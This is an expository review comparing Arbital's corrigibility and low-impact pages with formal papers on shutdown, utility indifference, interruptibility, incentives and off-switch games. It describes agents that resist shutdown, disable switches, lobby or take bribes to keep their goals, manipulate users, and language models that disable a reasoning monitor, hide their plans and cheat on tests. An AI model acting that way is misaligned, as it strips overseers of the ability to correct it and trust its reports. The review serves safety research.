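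Neither paper discusses butterfly effects or the pair of AIs that back each other up. Their gridworlds have no weather and only one AI. Krakovna and colleagues define a version of their measure that counts getting *near* a state as partly reaching it. This might help in a chaotic world, but they introduce it for worlds with too many states and don't test it. If either group had worked through Arbital's list, they would probably have mentioned chaos. The 2023 review of low-impact research, which does cite Arbital's page, treats chaotic effects such as weather as part of one of the field's three basic problems.

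The Correction test has no equivalent among the difficulties listed on Arbital's *Low impact* page. Arbital covered resistance to shutdown under corrigibility, and Turner's team included it in the design of an impact measure.

### What the papers cite

Krakovna and colleagues cite the 2016 MIRI report and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in their first sentence, which introduces the problem of side effects. They cite the report again, with Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 preprint, when they describe the "low impact" approach. In the acknowledgments, they thank Armstrong and Jessica Taylor, the report's first author, for "illuminating conversations".

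Armstrong wrote *Low impact versus low side effects*, a forum post from June 2017, just after one of those conversations with Krakovna. It explains how their projects differ. In his example, Venus gets one degree warmer while an AI is curing cancer. An AI that avoids bad side effects shouldn't care, because nobody on Earth is worse off. But a low-impact AI should treat the warming as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm a planet, and low impact is meant to keep an AI from using that kind of power.

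Arbital's page belongs on Armstrong's side of this distinction. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would hold up against an AI far more capable than people, whereas Krakovna's group wanted robots that avoid side effects such as breaking vases. The two problems overlap enough that ideas about one can be useful for the other, and the conversation shows how researchers could have picked up those ideas without reading Arbital.

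Turner and colleagues cite Krakovna's paper, Armstrong and Levinstein, and *Concrete Problems*, but not the 2016 report. They cite the 2015 corrigibility paper for the point that an agent should accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. They also cite another MIRI paper, Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, as evidence that a rival approach depends on designers correctly describing the goals people might have.

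Both groups had room for another reference, because there was so little to cite. In a review on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett found that very little work was published in the first five years after Armstrong's original suggestions. Barnett's fairly comprehensive survey of that early literature covered four papers, including Armstrong's.

Both papers began as preprints. Krakovna and colleagues later renamed theirs *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and presented it in 2019 at an AI safety workshop of IJCAI, a large AI conference. "Stepwise" refers to the baseline that Turner's group introduced. Turner's paper appeared as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* at the refereed AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2020.

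### What Turner wrote on the forums

Turner's forum posts suggest a closer connection to Arbital than his reference list does. He posts as TurnTrout, and *Worrying about the Vase*, from June 2018, proposes an earlier method called whitelisting, in which the designers list a few permitted kinds of change and the agent is penalized for all others. One fault he finds in existing measures is that an agent could cure cancer and then kill an equal number of people to keep its impact low. Arbital uses almost the same example, though he doesn't say where he got his.

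In the same post, he describes working out an idea about what should happen to an agent's goals when it revises its basic concepts, then discovering that Yudkowsky had already written what he calls a "novella" about it on Arbital. In a footnote, he says he looks for flaws in his own proposals by imagining Yudkowsky commenting that the idea "fails terribly because..." and letting his mind fill in the rest.

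Attainable utility preservation first appeared that September. Turner opens *Towards a New Impact Measure* by quoting a statement that an impact measure must capture "so much variance that there is no clever strategy" for evading it. He credits the words to "Safe Impact Measure" without naming a site or an author. They come from Arbital's short page of that name, a companion to its page on low impact.

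The resemblance continues after the quotation. Yudkowsky's recipe compares the AI's plan with a "privileged null action", a phrase Turner also uses in his definitions. Turner also says that small denominators are generally bad in a utility function, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the whiteboard, but explains why he thinks his own are harmless. He says he now believes that impact has a simple core, as Yudkowsky had hoped. In a list of requirements posted two weeks earlier, he had imagined a definition of impact that people and aliens would agree on. Arbital uses aliens for the same purpose, suggesting that they could invent a safe impact measure that people would also consider safe.

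Any one of the other similarities could be a coincidence, but the quotation can't be, and it makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the rest. These traces are gone from the formal paper, which calls the "privileged null action" a "no-op action" and takes the quotation in its introduction from *Concrete Problems*.

What Turner took from Arbital was mostly a standard to meet. The central idea, that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, isn't on either Arbital page. Yudkowsky measured impact by how far the world moves, and Turner presents his own measure as a break with that whole way of thinking. (He has since rejected another assumption of the post, that reward functions specify an agent's goals.)

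Readers of the post raised much the same worries. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, one reader doubted that the agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty severe enough to forbid every action would satisfy nearly all of Turner's requirements. Likewise, according to the page Turner had quoted, a safe measure must not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Another reader described a plan in which the agent releases a second agent to do the damage, which recalls Arbital's concern about AIs that build backups.

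A third objection was new. The reader thought that penalizing gains in ability might cripple an agent, because the agent can't distinguish an off-switch, which it should leave alone, from an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove.

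## Did work on interruptibility and incentives use Arbital's corrigibility subproblems?

Researchers have formally studied most of the subproblems that Arbital listed under corrigibility, but there is little sign that they got these problems from Arbital. For a statement of the problem, they usually cited the 2015 workshop paper by Soares and colleagues, which set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The research paper on interruptibility came first, and Arbital then reported on it.

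Most of the formal results come from four works. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about how a machine that learns by trial and error can avoid learning from interruptions. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, defines what it means for an agent to have a reason to control something, such as a person's opinions. Holtman's preprint *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first posted in 2019) describes the design of an agent that accepts a change of goal. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for making nearly any goal corrigible.

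### The subproblems and their matches

Arbital placed nine pages under corrigibility. Its definition of the term also requires an agent to keep any successor it builds corrigible, but this requirement has no page of its own.

| Arbital's subproblem | Closest formal work | What the work contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown problem | Holtman; *Corrigibility Transformation* | Agents that provably accept shutdown, under stated assumptions |
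| Utility indifference | Holtman | A repaired version of Armstrong's method |
| Interruptibility | Orseau and Armstrong | The original definition, older than Arbital's page |
| User manipulation | Everitt and colleagues | A test for whether an agent gains by influencing a person |
| Averting instrumental pressures | Everitt and colleagues | The same test, for any one variable |
| Programmer deception | *Corrigibility Transformation* | An experiment on hidden reasoning, but no definition |
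| Corrigible successors | Holtman; *Corrigibility Transformation* | Proofs, the second for a known list of dangerous actions |
| Problem of fully updated deference | Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* | A citation of Arbital's page |
| Averting self-improvement | None of these | |
| Hard problem of corrigibility | None of these | |

### Shutdown and utility indifference

Arbital's *Utility indifference* reduces shutdown to a "switch problem". An AI pursues its normal goal until someone presses a switch, and then pursues a second goal, such as shutting down safely. The AI should keep the switch working even if it can rewrite its own code. It also shouldn't prevent or cause a press.

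To make the AI indifferent to a press, Armstrong added a bonus to the second goal:

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

U_X is the normal goal and U_Y is the shutdown goal. Each maximum is the highest score the AI can expect on that goal. Suppose a robot can expect 10 from filling cauldrons and 4 from shutting down safely. The bonus for shutting down is then 6, so the robot expects 10 whether or not the switch is pressed, and it has no reason to guard the switch or press it.

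Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein found a flaw in this. Say the robot deletes its shutdown code, so that pressing the button would lead to a disaster worth −50 under the shutdown goal. The bonus rises to 60, which keeps the total at 10. The robot therefore loses nothing by deleting the code, and will delete it if that helps even slightly with the cauldrons.

Another proposal on the page has the AI act as if the chance of the switch being pressed were fixed, at 25% for example. But the AI could then try to use the switch to change the odds of other events. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit Earth, the AI commits to pressing the switch only if the asteroid hits, and reasons that the chance of a hit has now dropped to 25%. Arbital's main page on corrigibility wrongly called this rule utility indifference.

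### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong start with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 1 for carrying in a box, because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

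Trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data can introduce another bias, because the remaining trips may not be typical. The paper refers readers to a forum post for an example, apparently *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. If people interrupted only the most rewarding trips, for instance, the remaining data would make going outside look worse than it is.

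Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own behavior. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as well as an agent that expects none. In the stronger of their two versions, the condition is

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t grows

where hₜ is everything that has happened so far, interruptions included. V* is the future reward of the best possible policy if no more interruptions occur, and V^π is the future reward of the agent's learned policy on the same assumption.

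Whether a learner meets this condition depends on how it values the situation it has just reached. Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate for an action toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions a′ that the agent could take next. When someone stops the robot in the rain, Q-learning learns that standing still outside earns nothing. But it continues to value being outside by the best action available there, which is carrying a box.

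Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually took next. If people often force the robot to stop outside, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the value of being outside, and the bias returns. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption.

Interruptions leave Q-learning unaffected only in the limit. Before then, they still change what the agent experiences, and the proof requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. If people always interrupted the robot at the door, it would never learn what is outside. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the button, though less and less often. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic, computable world. On the schedule they use for that agent, the button would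 still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

They present this second result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, but it doesn't answer Arbital's version of that worry. In LessWrong's *Interruptibility*, which Yudkowsky last edited in February 2017, he points out that the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. An AI that foresees its first shutdown could resist before it has anything to learn from. An AI able to rewrite itself would also have no reason to keep the code that makes it interruptible. According to Arbital, Q-learning succeeds because the algorithm assumes that it will always take the best action and so cannot expect an interruption.

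That criticism is sound, but Arbital is less reliable on the details of the paper. Its page on utility indifference describes AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, as interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong reject AIXI because it may never learn to behave optimally, and modify a different agent instead. Among other questions, they leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible, and how to handle scheduled interruptions. An agent that knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it, and they expect such cases to need a different solution.

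The paper appeared at UAI, a refereed conference on reasoning under uncertainty. It cites the 2015 corrigibility paper and Armstrong's 2015 paper on utility indifference, but no Arbital page. Armstrong listed MIRI among his affiliations and had worked on both papers, so he would have known about the problem without reading Arbital.

### A test for incentives

Everitt and colleagues analyze incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes represent an agent's decision and its utility. Their main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system may gain by making them emotional.

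The method applies equally well to the robot with a stop button. Let D be its decision to jam the button or leave it alone, S whether it shuts down, and U its utility from a full cauldron:

D → S → U

A second arrow runs straight from D to U, because the robot's decision can also affect the cauldron in other ways.

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on S if, under every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

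E[U with S as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent observes. The left side changes only the part of the decision's effect that passes through S. Suppose again that there is a one-in-five chance of a press, and that jamming the button always works and costs nothing. The best policy is to jam it, for an expected utility of 1. If S instead behaved as it would with the button left alone, expected utility would be 0.8. The two differ, so the robot has an incentive to control its own shutdown. Because the definition requires only a difference, it also covers a robot that gains by causing a press.

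Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility, so we can tell that one is possible without knowing the numbers. Designers can therefore remove the incentive by cutting the path at either end. They could put the button out of the robot's reach, which removes the arrow from D to S, or stop shutdown from affecting its utility, which removes the arrow from S to U. Utility indifference is an attempt to do the second, as is the paper's remedy for the recommender, which is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

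The diagrams make precise a distinction that Arbital drew informally. Arbital warned against merely penalizing manipulation, and called for agents with no incentive to manipulate instead of agents that "want to deceive but can't". The diagrams show what having no incentive means, both for shutdown and for manipulating users. They don't cover the rest of the switch problem, because a robot that is indifferent to its button has no reason to keep it working and might still break it by accident while doing something else. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and its results depend on the diagram being accurate.

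*Agent Incentives*, a 2021 AAAI conference paper, cites neither Arbital nor the 2015 corrigibility paper. Where it discusses shutdown buttons, it cites the off-switch game, a formal model from Russell's group at Berkeley. The paper's content closely matches Arbital's subproblems, but it contains no evidence that Arbital was the source.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman worked much more directly from the 2015 corrigibility paper. He lists its five requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't prevent a press, doesn't cause one, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Soares and colleagues had shown that the designs they considered failed the requirement about successors. Holtman attributes part of that failure to their model, which put the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could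 alter it.

His example is a simulated factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step, an agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterward, while an electric car always earns 1. Left alone, the public presses the button after step 6. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a delay. The agent gains by lobbying, since nine petrol cars earn 18 and ten electric cars earn only 10. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by one step, the agent put it off until the last step.

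Holtman's correction gives the agent a one-time reward when the public presses the button. This reward equals what the agent could have earned under the old goal minus what it can earn under the new one. With 19 steps left, and ignoring Holtman's discount on later rewards, that is 380 − 190 = 190. With this correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, doesn't lobby in either direction, and switches to electric cars when the button is pressed.

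Holtman changes Armstrong's bonus to address the problem of deleted shutdown code. Roughly, Holtman calculates the bonus for an agent whose new goal is still intact. An agent that had damaged that goal would get less utility after the button is pressed, and the bonus wouldn't make up for the loss. The agent therefore has some reason to protect the goal and pass it on to any successor.

The agent's reason to keep the correction can be outweighed. In one simulation, a "Bribal Cat" offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six and then starts lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the Cat had to offer 5,006 cars. But he warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents, and would let anyone blackmail it by threatening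 to change its goal.

Holtman credits Armstrong and the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues with introducing corrigibility. That paper shaped the requirements and the example in his work. His first version also kept close to the paper's notation, while the second adopted the standard notation for sequential decisions so that more people could follow it.

### What newer papers define and cite

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as corrigible when the same actions would be best even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every authorized update. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain by preventing updates. The definition is narrower than Arbital's, which also forbids deceiving the operators.

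The construction has two steps. It first lets the agent refuse any update for free, so that there is no point in spending effort to prevent one. It then rewards the agent for each action as though it had refused, and adds a small bonus if it accepts:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and + 0 if it refuses

Q is the agent's prediction of how well it would do on its original goal. The agent optimizes only the reward for its current action, so it has no incentive to keep its goal for later.

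Suppose an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown, and a detour would let it disable the tile. Going straight across is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown but only 2 if it accepts, since it would probably never arrive. Taking the detour is worth 9. Under the transformed goal, with a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting is worth 11, going straight and refusing is worth 10, and the detour is worth at most 10, so the agent goes straight across and lets itself be shut down.

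Hudson tested this in a simulated room where the tile sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setup and 92% in another, about as often as the signal came. Agents trained with any other method accepted it in less than 10% of runs.

In another experiment, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it noticed a plan to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time. The theory predicts this, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. But the models were following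 a goal described in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training would instill it.

Hudson's extension to successor agents is weaker because it assumes a known set of actions that create incorrigible agents and penalizes all of them. This leaves open the problem Arbital called nearest unblocked strategy, since an agent could build its successor in a way that isn't in the set. Both Hudson's design and Holtman's also require that tampering with the update channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because neither otherwise gives it a reason not to tamper.

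Hudson cites the 2015 paper for the term "corrigible" and the requirements behind it. The reference list also includes Orseau and Armstrong, *Human Control*, and a later paper by Holtman, but nothing from Arbital. Hudson objects that safe interruptibility leaves the agent and its shutdown signals out of the modeled world. Yudkowsky had made a similar point on Arbital nine years earlier.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, also cites the 2015 paper, for the requirement that an agent not manipulate or deceive the people in charge. In this preprint, which panels of AI models reviewed over 45 rounds, Clark asks whether an AI that cares about human welfare would meet that requirement anyway. If 100 people out of 8 billion can override the AI, manipulating them harms at most one person in 80 million. That harm barely changes the total for an AI that adds up everyone's welfare, so the goal alone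 does little to protect the overseers. The argument assumes that the AI is sure of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. Both 2026 works use the 2015 paper as their source for corrigibility, though two works are a small sample of that year's research.

Clark cites Paul Christiano's blog post on corrigibility, which links to Arbital's article on the subject. Christiano says he will use the word "in the broadest possible sense". For him, a corrigible AI also keeps people informed, helps them work out what they want, and helps them acquire resources. Neither Holtman's nor Hudson's definition includes any of this. "Corrigibility" now refers both to a property that researchers can prove and to a general helpfulness that nobody has formalized.

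### The hard problem

According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an AI that saw itself as unfinished would check a surprising plan with people even if its own calculations strongly favored it. Ordinary uncertainty about its goal doesn't produce this behavior, because an AI that thinks its programmers' brains hold information about the goal might take the programmers apart to read it. The page suggests that this attitude may have a simple core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI.

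None of the four formal works attempts this. Their agents accept correction because of their rewards or learning rules, and never need to suspect that their goals are mistaken. A reader commenting on Arbital's page on utility indifference similarly complained that indifference treats "some of the symptoms" of a lack of intellectual humility. The reader thought mainstream researchers would be more open to corrigibility if MIRI presented it in terms of humility.

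The nearest later idea is an informal proposal by Max Harms of MIRI, made in an interview that Robert Wiblin summarized. Harms proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its *only* goal, since any other goal, such as curing cancer, gives it reasons to resist correction. This resembles the hoped-for simple core described on Arbital, but training toward it would still require some way to recognize corrigibility. Arbital's page warns that an AI could pass every test while it is less capable than people and behave differently once it is more capable. It therefore recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a working suspend button, and treating any general disposition toward corrigibility as a second line of defense.

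## Why do formal papers cite the problem of fully updated deference?

Formal papers cite Arbital's page on fully updated deference because it objects to the idea that an AI will let people switch it off as long as it is unsure what they want. Other researchers had turned that idea into a mathematical model. A paper that analyzes the model has to mention its known weaknesses, and for one of those weaknesses there was little else to cite. Two refereed papers, *Human Control* and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025), cite the page and use different parts of its argument.

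### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, models a robot and a human who both want whatever is best for the human. The human knows what a certain action is worth, but the robot doesn't. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can announce the action and wait while the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

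Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let being switched off be worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is what it expects from the better of its other two options. It waits if Δ is positive.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. Such a human allows every good action and stops every bad one, so waiting prevents only actions the robot would have avoided if it had known they were bad.

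The robot gains from leaving its off switch working only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning might hit the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed. The 2015 corrigibility paper at best made a robot indifferent to its switch, whereas the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it.

### When the robot stops deferring

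Real people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If the robot thinks the two values are equally likely, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 4.5 and acting at once is worth 0, so the robot waits. Once it is confident enough that the action is good, it acts without waiting.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
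|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The human is right 95% of the time, so the robot stops deferring once it is more than 95% confident that an action is good. Above that threshold, it expects the human to block a good action more often than a bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly different human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who errs 5% of the time about actions worth 10 would, under their formula, err about 43% of the time about actions worth 1. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait becomes

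Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. A nearly certain robot has a tiny first term, so even a fairly small chance of a mistaken correction will stop it from waiting.

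Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a fault. They argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, since the destination is already set and the toddler can't judge the driving. But they warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies also makes it less useful, because it asks about actions it should simply take. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available to the robot.

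Later versions of the game also depend on the robot's uncertainty. In the preprint *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference. The paper proves that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues likewise say that a robot has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off if it is sure what that human wants.

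### What Arbital added

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Arbital's page adds the option of resisting shutdown and studying the owner instead. Suppose the robot in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the action is good, but it could disable its switch, watch its owner for a week, and then judge the action correctly 99% of the time. The expected value of doing this is 0.5 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 = 4.9, more than the 4.5 it expects from waiting. The robot therefore resists even when it is as uncertain as it can be about the action. Uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but it can do that without a working off switch.

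Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this problem too. In their conclusion, they say an important limitation is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide. It is hard to tell who thought of this first, because their preprint dates from November 2016, while Arbital's page refers to the state of research in 2017 but traces the problem to MIRI's earlier work. The page doesn't mention the off-switch game, only inverse reinforcement learning, the general method of inferring someone's goals from their behavior.

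Arbital's page also considers a repair, in which the designers make the robot believe that it can't learn anything more by watching people, but this would remove its reason to defer. The robot defers only because it expects people to behave differently depending on what they want, so that seeing them reach for the switch tells it something about what they want. If it expects that, it also expects to learn by watching them.

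Permanent uncertainty doesn't help either. Once the robot expects no more useful evidence, it maximizes the probability-weighted average of the remaining possible goals, which is the same as having a fixed goal. In one of the page's examples, an AI can't tell whether the correct goal is paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score better on that average than anything people would do if they switched the AI off.

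According to the page, if someone could write down a set of hypotheses that the evidence would reliably narrow to people's true values, they could safely let the AI learn and improve itself at any speed, but nobody knew how to write such a set. If the true values aren't among the hypotheses, the AI will become confident in something false.

The robot thinks its owner wants a cauldron of water, wine or soup, but the owner actually wants the cauldron left empty on its shelf. Under all three hypotheses, the robot first has to carry the cauldron to the kitchen, and doing so is worth 10. The owner then presses the switch. Each hypothesis gives the same 5% chance of a mistaken press, so the press doesn't change the robot's beliefs. If the robot treats every press as a separate mistake, even the hundredth won't change them. Astral Codex Ten simplifies the problem to an AI that plans to fill the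 universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color.

If the owner tried to give the robot a better list of hypotheses, the robot would resist for the same reason it resists being switched off. It would expect the new list to lead it away from what it now counts as the right goal.

### Carey's counterexamples

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used small worked games to show how wrong hypotheses stop a robot from deferring to a human. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot helps a human whose goals it has to learn. Researchers now usually call such models *assistance games*. The paper appeared in 2018 at the peer-reviewed AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

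In Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The risky action's value depends on the human's preference, which only the human knows. A correctly programmed robot can learn the preference from the human's instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so nothing the robot learns about the human's preference can make it choose the safe action.

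In 5% of games, the robot has the sign error and the risky action is worth −50. The human loses an average of 2.5 per game from these errors. Since no game is worth more than 2, the human's average result is negative no matter what instructions they give.

Carey then tried several kinds of off switch:

- If the robot can decide whether to obey a shutdown instruction, the faulty robot ignores it, and the human still loses on average.
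- If the programmers force the robot to obey, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This is worth 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.
- If the robot can also take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it, and the losses return.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it always shuts down, even when it works properly. The average is 0.
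- If the robot gets a reward for shutting down that equals what it would otherwise have earned, as in a simple form of utility indifference, the result depends on a detail. If avoiding the switch costs the robot slightly, it accepts shutdown. If it gains slightly, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

These failures violate four of the requirements in the 2015 corrigibility paper. The off-switch game theorems remain true, but they assume that the robot has no such error. Carey points out that people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that would work even if the rest of the robot's program contained serious mistakes.

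This makes precise the part of Arbital's argument about hypotheses that leave out the truth. It doesn't cover the part about learning, because the faulty robot is wrong from the start and has no need to stall. The paper doesn't cite Arbital. Its only four references are Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference, the off-switch game, a related paper from Russell's group, and the 2015 corrigibility paper. MIRI supported the research, and Nate Soares of MIRI commented on drafts, so Carey could easily have heard the argument there. In an August 2017 blog post, *New paper*, MIRI calls Carey an assistant research fellow and describes the paper as a response to the off-switch game, again without mentioning Arbital.

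Other papers soon began citing Carey's paper for this worry. *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites it as one side of a debate about whether the way agents behave in this framework is a feature or a bug. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits it with showing that a robot may still resist correction if its designers have specified its uncertainty badly.

### Shutdown instructability

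Carey cited Arbital in 2023 in *Human Control*, written with Tom Everitt. The paper uses causal influence diagrams to describe an AI that first affects what a person asks for and then decides whether to obey. Its example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep its user talking. It can manipulate the user into not ending the conversation, or it can open a new window after the user has ended it.

They define a property called *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts:

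- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: the AI makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0. This rules out an AI that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

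Carey and Everitt prove that an AI with all three properties is worth at least 0 to the human on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is worth at least 0.

They also prove that if an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance, the human will be no worse off with it than with it shut down, however their values change, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant. The converse also holds. An AI that just works out what people want and does it lacks this guarantee. One of their chatbots manipulates its user, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. This happens to give the user the right result, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, they would be better off with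 no chatbot. The chatbot is rather like Arbital's fully updated AI, which may be right about what people want now but leaves them no way to correct it later.

Carey and Everitt cite Arbital twice. In their review of earlier work, they cite it alongside Carey's paper as evidence that an AI in an assistance game may ignore instructions if its prior (its initial beliefs) is inaccurate. They add that this makes instructions less able to correct important errors. They cite Arbital again, with three other works, when they discuss how often such an AI fails to be shutdown instructable.

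Their own counterexample concerns wrong beliefs about how people respond, not about what they value. A person wants one of three things, and the AI can either ask honestly or manipulate the person, which distorts the answer. If the AI knows how manipulation distorts the answer, it can correct for that, and it expects to do better by manipulating than by asking honestly. But if the person responds to manipulation differently than the AI expected, it misreads the answer and scores an average of −2/3. An AI that asked honestly and obeyed would score 2/3 however the person responds to manipulation.

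Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition has limits. An AI could satisfy it and still manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the total effect was good enough that a vigilant human wouldn't stop it. Their method for building a shutdown instructable AI also needs to know when the human is being vigilant, which depends on the human's true values. If designers knew those values, they could simply have the AI maximize them.

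### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* comes from the group that Arbital's argument seems to be aimed at. Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues wrote it at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They keep the human perfectly rational but drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

In their main example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is in the legacy style or the modern one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

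| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the person can't tell which code it has, so their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Averaged over all four cases, this policy gives (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then knows that a request means modern code, and so agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The best AI for this person therefore sometimes doesn't give them the chance to stop it, even though it shares their goal and they make no mistakes.

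Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Between the extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often, the opposite of what a designer would want. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always defers. If the human sees the whole number, the best AI defers on only one of the two types of code, though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

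None of these results depends on Arbital's argument. The paper's main text cites the page once, in a paragraph on limitations and future work. Garber and colleagues propose studying games with more than one round, because earlier work had discussed new incentives to avoid shutdown that might arise in them. They cite Arbital and a forum post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave for this. They used the page's point that an AI may have an incentive to stay on in order to learn, while Carey and Everitt used its warning about wrong hypotheses.

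### What defenders of assistance games reply

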